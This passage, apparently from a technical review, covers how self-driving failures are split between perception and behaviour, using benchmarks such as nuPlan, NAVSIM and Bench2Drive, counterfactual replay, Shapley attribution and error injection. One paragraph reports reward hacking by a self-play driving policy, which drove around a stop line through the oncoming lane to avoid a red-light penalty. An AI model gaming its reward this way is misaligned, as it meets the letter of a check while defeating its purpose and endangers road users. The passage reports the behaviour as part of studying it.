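Some objects are deliberately left unlabelled. The nuScenes annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. If a detector fails to find a pedestrian who is visible to the cameras but returns no lidar or radar signal, this is therefore not counted as a miss, even though the car could still hit her. Nor is failing to find a cyclist hidden behind a van, whom no detector could find but the car could also hit.

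Test data can also leak into training. *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (Shahbaz and Agarwal, 2026) reports that in a 2026 challenge for detectors that combine roadside and vehicle sensors, 44 of the 50 test frames were also in the released data, with their labels. The paper's detector had an mAP of 0.85. Replacing its output on those 44 frames with the released labels raised the score to 0.99, although the detector was no better.

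Objects outside the list of scored classes do not affect the result. The nuScenes annotators labelled 23 classes, but the detection score covers only ten, excluding animals, ambulances and people in wheelchairs. The ranking for Waymo's 3D detection challenge covers only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Neither score includes the colour of traffic lights, so a detector that cannot tell red from green could still lead both rankings.

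Another limit of planner-based scores is that they depend on the planner engineers choose. Guo and colleagues point out that the PKL planner has no access to the car's route, so at a junction it may not be able to determine whether the car will turn left or right, and therefore which missed objects matter. Schreier and colleagues warn that their results come from a single planner and that others might rely on different features of the detected objects.

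## Testing behaviour with perfect perception

To test behaviour on its own, engineers replace the perception system's output with ground truth. The planner then receives the true position, size and speed of every road user, so a crash cannot result from the perception system missing or misplacing a cyclist. Any remaining failure is behavioural, unless the simulator caused it. Engineers call a planner that receives ground truth a privileged planner.

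### Simulating objects instead of images

Most of these tests use an object-level simulator, which represents the street as a list of vehicles, people and lanes and produces no camera images or lidar data. Every tenth of a second or so, the planner receives the list and returns a path. The simulator moves the car along the path, moves the other vehicles and people, and updates the list. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) explains that such simulators are fast enough for large-scale training, while photorealistic ones are relatively slow.

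Moving everyone else is the difficult part. The simplest method is to replay what people did in a recording, which gives realistic movements but no reactions to the car. The usual alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets each vehicle's acceleration:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v* ÷ *v*₀)⁴ − (*g*₀ ÷ *g*)²]

Here *a* is the vehicle's maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v*₀ the speed its driver wants and *g* the gap to the vehicle ahead. The gap the driver wants, *g*₀, grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing. Suppose a driver travelling at 11 metres per second wants to reach 13. If the gap is twice what she wants, she accelerates gently, at 0.24*a*. If it is half what she wants, she brakes at 3.5*a*. An IDM driver reacts to the car, but the model leaves out distractions such as phones and gestures such as waving someone through.

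### nuPlan and its harder subsets

Motional's nuPlan is the main benchmark for privileged planners. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) described plans to release 1,500 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. *CarPLAN* (2026) gives the size as 1,300 hours, with 75 types of scenario. The benchmark has an open-loop test and two closed-loop tests, one with replayed traffic and one with vehicles that react to the planner's driving.

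Each closed-loop scenario gets a score from 0 to 100. A serious violation, such as an at-fault collision, can reduce the score to zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted average that includes progress, comfort and time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit something if nobody changed course. The score does not penalise running red lights.

The ground truth in nuPlan contains some errors because Motional labelled the recordings with perception software. That software was more accurate than the software in a car, since it could use later parts of the recording and did not have to run in real time, but the planner still receives its errors as if they were real objects.

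PDM-Closed, a planner that follows hand-written rules, does well here with a simple method. It finds a sequence of lanes to follow and generates 15 candidate paths by combining five speeds with three positions in the lane. It then simulates each candidate and picks the one with the best score. The simulation assumes that everyone else keeps moving at a constant speed in the same direction, so on the invented street it would forecast that the cyclist rides straight through the parked van.

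Even so, PDM-Closed scores 92.1 with reactive traffic on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The table compares it with other planners on Val14 and two harder sets, also with reactive traffic. The figures come mainly from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026).

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan |
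|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Look's best textbook planner | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 69.2 | 24.7 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, with rules | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
| Mosaic | Learned and rule-based planners combined | 94.2 | – | 54.1 |

Test14-hard consists of scenarios in which the planner PDM-Closed did badly. According to *RAD-LAD* (2026), many of them are manageable for a planner that can change lanes, which PDM-Closed cannot do. The paper's rule-based planner, RAD, can change lanes and scores 80.5. The difficulty of Test14-hard is therefore partly specific to PDM-Closed.

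The interPlan set is a better test of unusual situations, though it has only 80 scenarios, ten of each type. Mosaic scores 86 when a pedestrian steps out away from a crossing, but only 30 when it has to avoid crashed cars, 27 when overtaking parked vehicles and 18 in construction zones. A car loses points for getting stuck as well as for crashing, so a low score does not necessarily mean a crash. Still, Mosaic had accurate positions for the obstacles and dealt with them badly. In a construction zone, such a failure is behavioural under the narrow convention but could be perceptual under the broad one.

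On ordinary scenes, by contrast, planners have few real failures left. Le Large and colleagues inspected all 16 at-fault collisions of the planner Mosaic on the Val14 benchmark. Five scenarios began with the car already in a collision or unable to avoid one. Five more collisions involved unstable or non-existent objects that nuPlan replayed as real. In two, another road user caused the crash, but it counted as the car's fault under the scoring rule. The researchers attributed the last four to noise in the labels and to the assumption that other road users keep a constant velocity.

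Simple changes to the planner had already prevented several other crashes. PDM-Closed originally made an emergency stop for a predicted collision only if it was travelling below 5 metres per second. Le Large and colleagues removed this speed condition and roughly doubled the braking force, and its at-fault collisions fell from 25 to 17. The eight prevented collisions were behavioural failures by the usual counterfactual test, since the perception input had not changed.

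Val14 can expose a bad planner, but it is far too small to measure how often a good one crashes. Its 1,118 scenarios last about 15 seconds each, less than five hours in total, while Shashua estimates that human drivers have one at-fault crash per 50,000 hours. Researchers also chose the scenarios by type, so the collision rate on Val14 doesn't show how often a planner would crash in typical driving, where even four collisions in 1,118 such scenarios would be far too many for a robotaxi.

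### Learning to drive without human examples

Simulators that generate their own traffic allow much longer tests. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy in the Gigaflow simulator. Each simulated world held up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one neural network. Each road user was rewarded for reaching its destination and penalised for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration.

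The researchers randomly varied the size of these rewards and penalties, so some drivers were cautious while others ran red lights or even drove against traffic. No driver had access to the others' settings. In one training run, the network drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The training used no recordings of human driving.

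The policy then scored 93.8 on Val14 with reactive traffic, above the previous best of 92.1. It had 15 collisions there, and the researchers blamed none of them on its driving. Nine came from invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights. On Waymax, Waymo's object-level simulator, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged five of those collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They were judging their own policy, but they published videos of the failures.

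In a separate long-run test, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents, defined as collisions or leaving the road. US drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, but the two rates are not comparable. Every road user in the long-run test was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, so the test measured how safely careful drivers of one kind drive among each other. The researchers also reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and let the copies update their actions more often.

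The policy also received the sizes, positions and speeds of nearby road users directly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added some noise and hid some information during training, but they acknowledge that they largely left perception out. They had not tried the policy in a real car. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes a step towards including perception by training on simple, non-photorealistic rendered images instead of object lists.

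Gigaflow is still strong evidence against one part of the 2021 argument that behaviour is the bottleneck, namely that a planner can learn rare interactions only from vast amounts of recorded driving. The amount of simulated driving need not be as large as Gigaflow's either, since *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on the same nuPlan test with a thousandth of the simulated experience.

However, good results depend on choosing the right rewards. Sisask and colleagues tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks about a tenth the size of Apple's. On one set of routes in the CARLA driving simulator, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Perception was perfect, so the failures were behavioural.

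For example, the training penalised a car for crossing its lane's stop line on a red light. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Engineers call this reward hacking, because the policy avoided the penalty without doing what the penalty was meant to teach. In ISO's terms, the cause is an insufficiency of specification.

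Sisask and colleagues also staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one approaching from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one case. The copies had learned to avoid each other in a way that did not follow the law and that a human driver on the main road would not expect.

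### NAVSIM and the remaining failures of FlowR2A

NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings, tests perception and planning together. The driving system receives real camera images and lidar data and returns a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then drives the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The system cannot revise its path, so the test falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing.

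The first version's score, called PDMS, is:

PDMS = *N* × *D* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*C*) ÷ 12

*N* is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. *D* is 0 if any part of the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. *P* measures progress, *T* shows whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, and *C* shows whether it drives comfortably. A safe, comfortable path with 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or 92 out of 100. The same path would score 50 if the car failed to keep a safe time to collision, and 0 if it caused a collision with another road user.

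*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 92.8 for its driving system. Human drivers score 94.5, according to *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), while a network given only the car's own motion scores 65.6. FlowR2A's score is close to the human one, but this version of the test does not penalise running red lights.

The second version adds penalties for running red lights and driving the wrong way. It also adds a hard set that includes artificial views from slightly different starting positions, to test whether the system can recover from small errors. On this set, a privileged planner scores only 51.3, which is about 20 points above Nguyen and colleagues' best camera-based network (31.4) but about 49 points short of a perfect score. At least some of the difficulty in these scenes therefore lies outside perception.

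FlowR2A generates 60 possible paths, and a small network called the mode selector picks one. Li and colleagues also show four cases where the system still fails. In one, the car hits a vehicle that came into view only partway through the planned path and that the perception network had missed. In the others, the car follows the vehicle ahead too closely, drifts off the edge of the drivable area, or chooses an unsafe path when most of the 60 were safe.

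Li and colleagues conclude that FlowR2A's main limits are how much of the scene its perception covers and how well its selector chooses, and they consider the selector easier to improve. A wrong choice among mostly safe paths is clearly a behavioural failure, because a better choice would have prevented the failure with the same perception. The failure involving the missed vehicle is harder to classify, because the vehicle was not yet visible when the system committed to its path, and a real car would have replanned once the vehicle appeared.

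The four cases illustrate types of failure, but Li and colleagues do not count how often each type occurs. Their other results suggest that, on average, the selector has little effect on safety. FlowR2A scored 98.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions with a single path, and 98.8 when it had 60 to choose from. Having more paths mostly improved progress.

### Privileged teachers and sensor-based students

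CARLA can render camera images and provide the exact position of everything in them, so researchers can give a privileged planner and a sensor-based system the same test. Bench2Drive, a benchmark in CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 metres each. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Its success rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction. Longest6 v2 uses the same driving score on 36 routes of about 2 kilometres.

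The sensor-based system usually learns by imitating a privileged planner, so researchers call the two the student and the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues compared two rule-based teachers, PDM-Lite and their own LEAD, with several versions of a student called TransFuser:

| System | Input | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive success | Longest6 v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Ground truth | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 |
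| LEAD | Ground truth, mostly limited to what the student could detect | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 |
| TransFuser v6, large | Cameras, lidar, radar | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 |
| TransFuser v6, small | Cameras, lidar | 94.7 | 85.6% | 52 |
| TransFuser v6, small | Cameras | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 |
| TransFuser v5 | Cameras, lidar | 83.5 | 67.3% | 23 |

The best student fails on 13.2% of Bench2Drive routes and LEAD on 3.4%. The two differ in their planners as well as their perception. LEAD follows rules written for CARLA, while the student is a neural network that has learned to imitate it. Perception may therefore not account for the whole gap of 9.8 percentage points, which is about three-quarters of the student's failures.

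The teacher may also be hard to imitate. If a teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student's cameras show only the van, so the student may learn to brake for vans in general or to ignore the example. A teacher that knows every vehicle's exact speed can pass through small gaps that would be dangerous for a student with only rough estimates. The teacher also received the whole route in detail, while the student received only the next target point and sometimes steered straight for it, regardless of traffic in the way.

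Nguyen and colleagues reduced these mismatches one at a time. LEAD ignores road users outside the student's view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room when turning across oncoming traffic. Training the older student on LEAD's driving instead of PDM-Lite's raised its Longest6 score from 22.5 to 34.1. Changing how the network used the target point raised the score to 40.7, and supplying three target points raised it to 42.1.

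These changes closed almost 40% of the gap to the teacher's score of 73 without any change to the student's sensors. The route problems had also occurred in clear weather and light traffic, where perception was easy. Much of the original gap was therefore due to how the student had learned to drive. Perception still matters, because adding lidar to the cameras in the small version of TransFuser v6 reduced failures on Bench2Drive from 20.5% of routes to 14.4%.

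When ground truth stands in for perfect perception, it can include a cyclist behind a van whom no sensor could detect. A planner that receives it may therefore avoid crashes that no real perception system could help to prevent. The LEAD teacher did without most of this hidden information and had a higher success rate than PDM-Lite, so on these routes, at least, a planner did not need most of it to drive well.

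The gap is much wider on longer routes in an unfamiliar town. Routes in CARLA's Town13 test average 12.4 kilometres and include about 100 difficult situations each. On a version of the driving score adjusted for distance, PDM-Lite scored 58.5 and TransFuser v6 scored 4.0. TransFuser v6 reached 14.7 when its training included the town, so part of the gap comes from unfamiliar surroundings, which can affect both perception and planning.

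A cleaner comparison keeps perception fixed and changes only the planner. *Look* reports such a comparison for UniAD, an end-to-end network that also outputs the objects it has detected. The test used HUGSIM, which renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, a textbook planner that received the same perception output completed the route.

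Look attributes those 31 crashes to the planner, not to perception. By the usual counterfactual test they are behavioural failures, but some could also be perception failures, because UniAD's planner might also have avoided them with more accurate perception. In 131 of the other runs, both planners hit a car. Look did not give the planners the true positions of the cars, so it is unknown how many of these crashes better perception would have prevented.

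Look's experiments also suggest that the best planner with perfect perception may not be the best with real perception, so engineers who choose a planner only by its score with perfect perception may choose the wrong one. On nuPlan, with ground truth and replayed traffic, a planner that chooses among many sampled paths scored 90.0, and one that adjusts a single path step by step scored 81.6. With UniAD's perception in HUGSIM, planners closely related to the first scored about 35, while the second scored 41.8. The two simulators also differ in other ways that may have affected the scores, such as whether the planner has a detailed map and whether it loses points for using the oncoming lane.

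### Whether simulated people are too predictable

One objection to all the tests with ground truth is that real people are less predictable than simulated ones. PDM-Closed assumes that everyone keeps a constant velocity and still scores 92 on nuPlan, which suggests that the traffic there is easy to anticipate. If so, a high score with perfect perception is weak evidence of how a car would behave on a real street.

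*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this objection. The researchers trained a driving policy only among copies of itself, then tested it on 10,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings. It collided in 1.0% of scenarios when copies controlled the other road users, but in 2.7% when those road users replayed the recorded movements of real people. *SPACeR* (2025) also warns that policies trained by self-play may be unable to coordinate safely with humans.

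A fairly small amount of human driving data may be enough to reduce the problem. When Cornelisse and colleagues added 30 minutes of it to the training, at-fault collisions with the recorded people fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. But the recorded people could not react, so the test does not show how well the policy would handle drivers who respond to it.

Simulated people can also behave less sensibly than real ones, for example by walking into a stopped car, which makes a planner look worse. In the Waymax test, the researchers blamed 56% of Gigaflow's collisions on the IDM traffic, which sometimes swerved directly into the car. A benchmark can therefore overstate some dangers and understate others, and the score does not show which error is larger.

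Another reply is to make the traffic difficult on purpose. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes testing planners on Test14-hard with normal simulated traffic, and again with up to two road users at a time acting as adversaries. HUGSIM includes cars that steer at the car under test, and in those scenarios neither UniAD's planner nor Look's best textbook planner averaged more than 14 out of 100. Such tests expose weaknesses that normal traffic would not, but they do not show how often real drivers behave this way, and some of the crashes may be unavoidable.

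Staged tests on a closed track use a real car, with real brakes and tyres, instead of a simulated one. Waymo stages conflicts in this way and compares its cars' responses with those of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. The traffic disturbances in ISO 34502, such as a car cutting in, are suitable scenarios for these tests.

For example, a dummy cyclist might move into the lane 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 metres per second. As in the rain test, the car needs 18.4 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but only 10.9 metres if it brakes at 8. If the planner limits the car to comfortable braking, the car will hit the dummy unless it steers round the dummy.

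On a test track, engineers can make perception easy, though not perfect, by testing in daylight with one clearly visible dummy. They can also measure the dummy's true position and compare it with the position in the car's logs. If the software located the dummy accurately in time to stop and the car still hit it, the cause was either a behavioural failure or a braking fault.

The dummy follows a script, so a track test cannot resolve the objection about predictable people. Engineers can use the test to check the simulator's model of the car by running the same conflict on the track and in simulation, then comparing when the car brakes and where it stops. To check the simulated people, they need recordings of how real drivers, cyclists and pedestrians respond to a self-driving car on public roads.

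## Assigning a failure to one part by rerunning it

Tests with perfect perception show how often a planner fails on its own. To find out why a particular car crashed, engineers can use counterfactual replay, in which they reconstruct the crash in a simulator, correct one part of the software and run the simulation again. If the car hits a cyclist when it relies on its own perception but avoids her when it receives her true position, perception was a cause.

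*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of this method, applied to software that captions photographs. A detector listed what was in the picture, a language model turned the list into sentences, and a ranker ordered them. Online workers corrected one component's output, and the rest of the system then ran as usual. Without corrections, 57.8% of captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector raised this to 68.0%, the language model to 59.3%, the ranker to 73.6%, and all three to 86.9%. The system's designers had assumed that a better detector would help more than a better ranker.

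### Replaying a crash step by step

For a self-driving car, investigators first reconstruct the scene and confirm that the original software still crashes. They then rerun the scene with only perception corrected, with only the planner replaced, and with both changes.

The reconstruction needs a map, the true movements of everyone nearby, the state of any traffic lights, the software version the car was running when it crashed, and whatever that software had stored from earlier frames. If the car failed to detect a cyclist, someone has to find the cyclist in the raw sensor data or in footage from another camera, because the car's log of detected objects will not include them.

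Engineers then run the unchanged software several times, because a crash may not recur in every run. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reduced this variation in *MoDitector* by using the CARLA simulator's synchronised mode. If the crash never recurs, the reconstruction probably lacks something important, such as the glare that washed out the camera image. If the unchanged software crashes in 60% of reruns, one safe run after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked, since 40% of runs are safe anyway. Five safe runs in a row would happen only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵) if the correction had no effect.

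The result also depends on when the correction begins. On the invented street, the car closes on the cyclist at 6 metres per second. If the correction begins when she is 2 metres away, a third of a second before impact, almost no repair will prevent the crash, so it will look unavoidable. If it begins a minute earlier, the car may reach the van after she has passed it, and so avoid the crash for reasons unrelated to the repair. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* therefore restarts only shortly before the failure. *CounterPlay* (2026) retries failed episodes of simulated driving. It uses a network to estimate how well an episode will turn out, and restarts from the last saved moment when that estimate was still high enough.

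To correct only perception, engineers give the original planner an accurate list of objects. The list should leave out anything the sensors could not have detected. Otherwise, engineers could mistake a failure to detect an object hidden behind a van for a perception error. Engineers can also correct one object at a time to find out which error mattered. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) does something similar in the CARLA simulator, removing objects from the scene one by one and measuring how the car's driving changes.

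Correct input can make the result worse. When Nushi and colleagues' workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%, partly because the language model could not form sensible sentences from some of the corrected words. A planner could have the same problem. If a detector consistently places obstacles a metre too close to the car, engineers may have narrowed the planner's safety margins to compensate, and the car would then pass too close to obstacles when given their true positions.

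Replacing only the planner is harder because the perception system has to stay the same while the car moves differently. If the new planner slows down before the van, the detector may find the cyclist sooner, but replaying the recorded detections would leave out that earlier detection. Engineers can instead render new sensor data for the new path or use a statistical model of the detector's errors.

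The result also depends on the reference planner, which engineers substitute for the original. An extremely cautious planner would make nearly every failure count as behavioural, so a fair one has to complete ordinary trips in a normal time. It should receive the same perception output as the original and have no knowledge of how the crash happened, and engineers should choose it before they look at the failures. Trying several reference planners would show how much the number of behavioural failures depends on the choice.

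Simulated traffic can make a repair look better or worse than it is. Recorded drivers cannot brake for a car that slows down, which can make a good repair look useless. If simulated drivers react faster than real ones, a poor repair can look good. Running each case with both recorded and reactive traffic shows which results depend on the type of traffic.

Finally, engineers give the true list of objects to the reference planner. This identifies crashes that the two corrections prevent only when combined. If the car still crashes, the cause may be a control error or a fault in the simulation, or the crash may have been unavoidable.

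### An example with 100 failures

Suppose engineers replay 100 failures of one system. Correct perception prevents 55 of them, the reference planner prevents 50, and both corrections together prevent 90. Case by case, the results are:

| What prevented the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| Correct perception, but not the reference planner | 30 |
| The reference planner, but not correct perception | 25 |
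| Either correction alone | 25 |
| Only both corrections together | 10 |
| Nothing | 10 |

There are several defensible ways to turn these results into a share for each part:

| What counts towards a part's share | Perception | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Only failures that correcting the other part would not have prevented | 30 | 25 |
| Those failures plus half of the shared ones | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| All failures that correcting this part alone would have prevented | 55 | 50 |
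| All failures in which correcting this part could have helped | 65 | 60 |

The usual counterfactual test gives 55 and 50. But from the same replays, someone can quote 30 to call perception a minor problem or 65 to call it the main one.

The even split is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a contributor's average marginal contribution over all possible orders. Here there are two orders. Correcting perception first prevents 55 failures. Correcting it after the planner raises the total from 50 to 90, which prevents another 40. Perception's share is the average of the two:

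perception = ½ × [55 + (90 − 50)] = 47.5

planning = ½ × [50 + (90 − 55)] = 42.5

The Shapley value is convenient for reporting because the shares add up to the 90 failures that the two corrections can prevent. But splitting the shared cases evenly is a convention, and the replays do not show that each part was half responsible. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces the losses of automated financial agents to their decisions and to infrastructure faults, cites an argument that failures in multi-agent systems can often be plausibly attributed in more than one way.

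The totals of 55, 50 and 90 are enough to calculate the Shapley value, but they do not reveal how many cases overlap. If no failure that one correction prevents comes back when engineers make both, the same totals fit anything between these extremes:

| What prevented the failure | Least overlap | This example | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct perception only | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| The reference planner only | 35 | 25 | 0 |
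| Either correction alone | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Only both together | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The number of failures that only correct perception would prevent could therefore be from 5 to 40, and the number in which it could have helped from 55 to 90. To find the overlap, engineers have to rerun every failure with every combination of corrections and keep the results for each case.

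This takes time but is feasible. A simulated drive in Wang and colleagues' experiments took about three minutes to process, so running 100 failures ten times each in all four combinations would take roughly 200 hours on one machine. Treating prediction as a separate part would double the combinations to eight. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) shows a similar need for complete results in another field. It could calculate exact Shapley values for 18 AI models only because every model had already attempted all 880 problems.

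Even then, 100 failures are too few to say which part matters more in this example. The difference between 47.5 and 42.5 comes entirely from the 30 to 25 split among the 55 failures that only one of the corrections prevented. Tossing a coin 55 times would often give a split at least that uneven. Engineers would also have to weight the failures by severity before treating the results as shares of risk.

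### What published replays have found

*MoDitector* is probably the published experiment closest to this procedure. Wang and colleagues tested Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules, in four simulated situations, including merging onto a highway and turning left at an uncontrolled intersection. They searched for crashes in which only one module made an error in the last half second. They then reran each crash with that module's output replaced, starting at its first error in that half second.

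| Module in error | Crashes found (average of three runs) | Prevented by replacing its output |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 89.3% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 100% |

The 100% figure for planning is little evidence of how good planners are, because the replacement was simply to brake immediately. Perception and prediction were given true values instead, and the remaining crashes happened mainly because later modules still made unsafe decisions. About one in ten crashes attributed to perception alone would therefore fail the usual counterfactual test, even though no other module had a recorded error.

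The search deliberately looked for failures of each module in turn, so its crash counts don't show each module's share of failures either. Two older search methods, which looked for crashes of any kind, give a better idea of how often causes overlap. In 47 of the 98 crashes found by one method, and 190 of the 265 found by the other, the errors were not confined to exactly one module. Wang and colleagues say that several modules typically made errors before these crashes. They did not replay the crashes, but they suggest that correcting one module might have prevented some of them. If real failures are similar, the balance between perception and behaviour could change considerably depending on how shared cases are counted.

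In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) looked for causes in more detail. They replayed an accident from recorded positions, changing the surroundings until the accident no longer happened. They then restored the surroundings and searched for a software setting that would prevent the accident. They tested this method on 144 accidents of 12 types.

In one example, a driving system called LAV stops unnecessarily in a roundabout, where another car could hit it from behind. One of its networks estimates from camera images whether the car should brake. A red truck, which from a particular angle shares some features with a red traffic light, raises the estimate from nearly zero to about 0.2, above LAV's braking threshold of 0.1. The car continues if the truck is removed or if the threshold is raised to 0.5.

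Feng and colleagues identify the threshold as the misconfiguration. By the usual test, though, this is both a behavioural failure and a perception failure, because a network that did not confuse the truck with a red light would also have prevented the stop. The replay also does not show that 0.5 is a better threshold in general, because with that setting LAV might drive through a real red light that the network scored at only 0.4. A reference planner that prevents the failures under study should therefore also be tested on many drives that originally went well.

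### Adding errors to safe drives

Error injection reverses the experiment. Engineers start with a simulation with perfect perception, add realistic errors, and count the additional crashes. They don't need a collection of real failures and can repeat the test thousands of times.

The realism comes from a perception error model, which takes the true list of objects and returns a list with mistakes like those of a real detector. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such models by running the perception software of Baidu's Apollo on the nuScenes recordings and comparing its output with the labels. They divided the area around the car into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and grouped objects by four levels of visibility. For each combination, they estimated how often the software lost and found objects, and how far off its position estimates were. Where a zone had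 little data, they also used data from neighbouring zones.

The chance of losing or finding an object depends on whether the software detected it in the previous frame. If *a* is the chance of losing a detected object and *b* is the chance of finding a missed one, then in the long run:

share of frames missed = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

average length of a miss = 1 ÷ *b* frames

Suppose two error models both miss a cyclist in 5% of frames, at ten frames per second. In the first, every frame is independent, so *b* is 0.95 and an average miss lasts about a tenth of a second, during which the gap on the invented street shrinks by 60 centimetres. In the second, *b* is 0.1, so an average miss lasts a second and the gap shrinks by 6 metres. Injecting independent errors would make the planner look much safer than it is.

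In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) made the Apollo driving software follow another vehicle in simulation. Detecting the vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could often avoid a collision despite a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

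Short interruptions were more harmful when a pedestrian walked across the road. The software detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated the detection as a new object. It then could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path, and it did not brake. In another test, with a pedestrian in the road, the car failed even with perfect perception. The researchers attributed this to a weakness in Apollo's decision-making. Without the perfect-perception run, engineers could have blamed the injected errors for that failure.

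The 2023 study compared sensors by running each of three scenarios 500 times per sensor set. With only a front camera, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs and within a metre of a slower vehicle in 61.6%. With lidar, alone or combined with camera and radar, it never came that close. The camera-based software detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar-based software, but estimated the pedestrian's position too inaccurately for the planner to predict a collision.

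When the scenario included both the slower vehicle and the pedestrian, the camera-only car came within a metre in 59.0% of runs. Piazzoni and colleagues explain that the car drove more slowly because there were two potential obstacles. The same perception system was therefore much less dangerous around a pedestrian when a second obstacle led the planner to slow the car.

These results come from old software, and the error model never produces false objects. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to imitate a detector's errors, including false objects and errors that affect several objects at once, such as a row of parked cars all detected as facing the wrong way. The team tested it with a planner trained on human driving. With one real detector, BEVFormer, 3.20% of planned paths led to a collision within three seconds. With the most typical imitated errors,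 the rate was similar, at 3.36%.

A search for the most harmful errors that were still plausible under the model then found ones that raised the collision rate from 3.20% to 6.20%. This shows that the planner is sensitive to errors a detector might make, but not how often a detector makes them. There was also no run with perfect perception, so the comparison does not show how much of the original 3.20% was due to the detector. The test was open-loop, so the planner could not revise its path, which might have let it recover from some of the errors.

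Wang and colleagues injected simpler errors into 100 simulated drives that had gone well. Resizing or shifting the detected boxes by up to 10% made about 3% of drives fail, and changing them by up to 50% made about 19% fail. Moving the predicted positions of other road users by up to 10 centimetres made about 1% fail, and moving them by up to a metre made about 45% fail. These results don't show that prediction is the weaker part, because the sizes of the two kinds of error are not comparable and the researchers chose them without measuring how often each module makes such errors.

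Engineers can estimate perception's contribution to the risk by subtracting the crash rate with perfect perception from the rate with injected errors. This requires a representative set of drives and an error model that matches the real detector. The difference in crash rates applies only to the planner tested, and includes crashes that a better planner would also have prevented. Piazzoni and colleagues say that properly validating an error model fitted to real data would require physical tests, because the car has to behave as it would with its actual perception system.

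### Automating the diagnosis

Replaying every failure by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis. Feng and colleagues compare the messages between modules in a crash with those in a safe run to find the first module whose output differs. They use this only to narrow the search for a faulty setting. If the method were used to assign blame in general, it could blame perception too often, because perception comes early in the chain and makes many harmless errors. *SETA* (2026) therefore adds a statistical measure of how strongly each module's errors are associated with failures of the whole system.

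Researchers can test such tools on crashes whose cause they already know. *ACAV* (2024) describes a tool that analyses recordings of simulated crashes. When its developers put known faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 crash recordings, the tool identified the causal events in 96% of crashes triggered by prediction errors and 86% of those triggered by planning errors. Both are behavioural faults, so these figures do not measure how well the tool distinguishes perception failures from behavioural ones. Deliberately inserted faults may also be easier to find than the combinations of small errors that occur naturally.

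Vision-language models can name the cause of a failure without access to the software's modules. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, gave GPT-4o images of failures by end-to-end driving networks, with the networks' output drawn on them. GPT-4o chose a category of cause, then described the cause in words. Its category agreed with experts' labels 91.85% of the time, but only 27 failures had been labelled.

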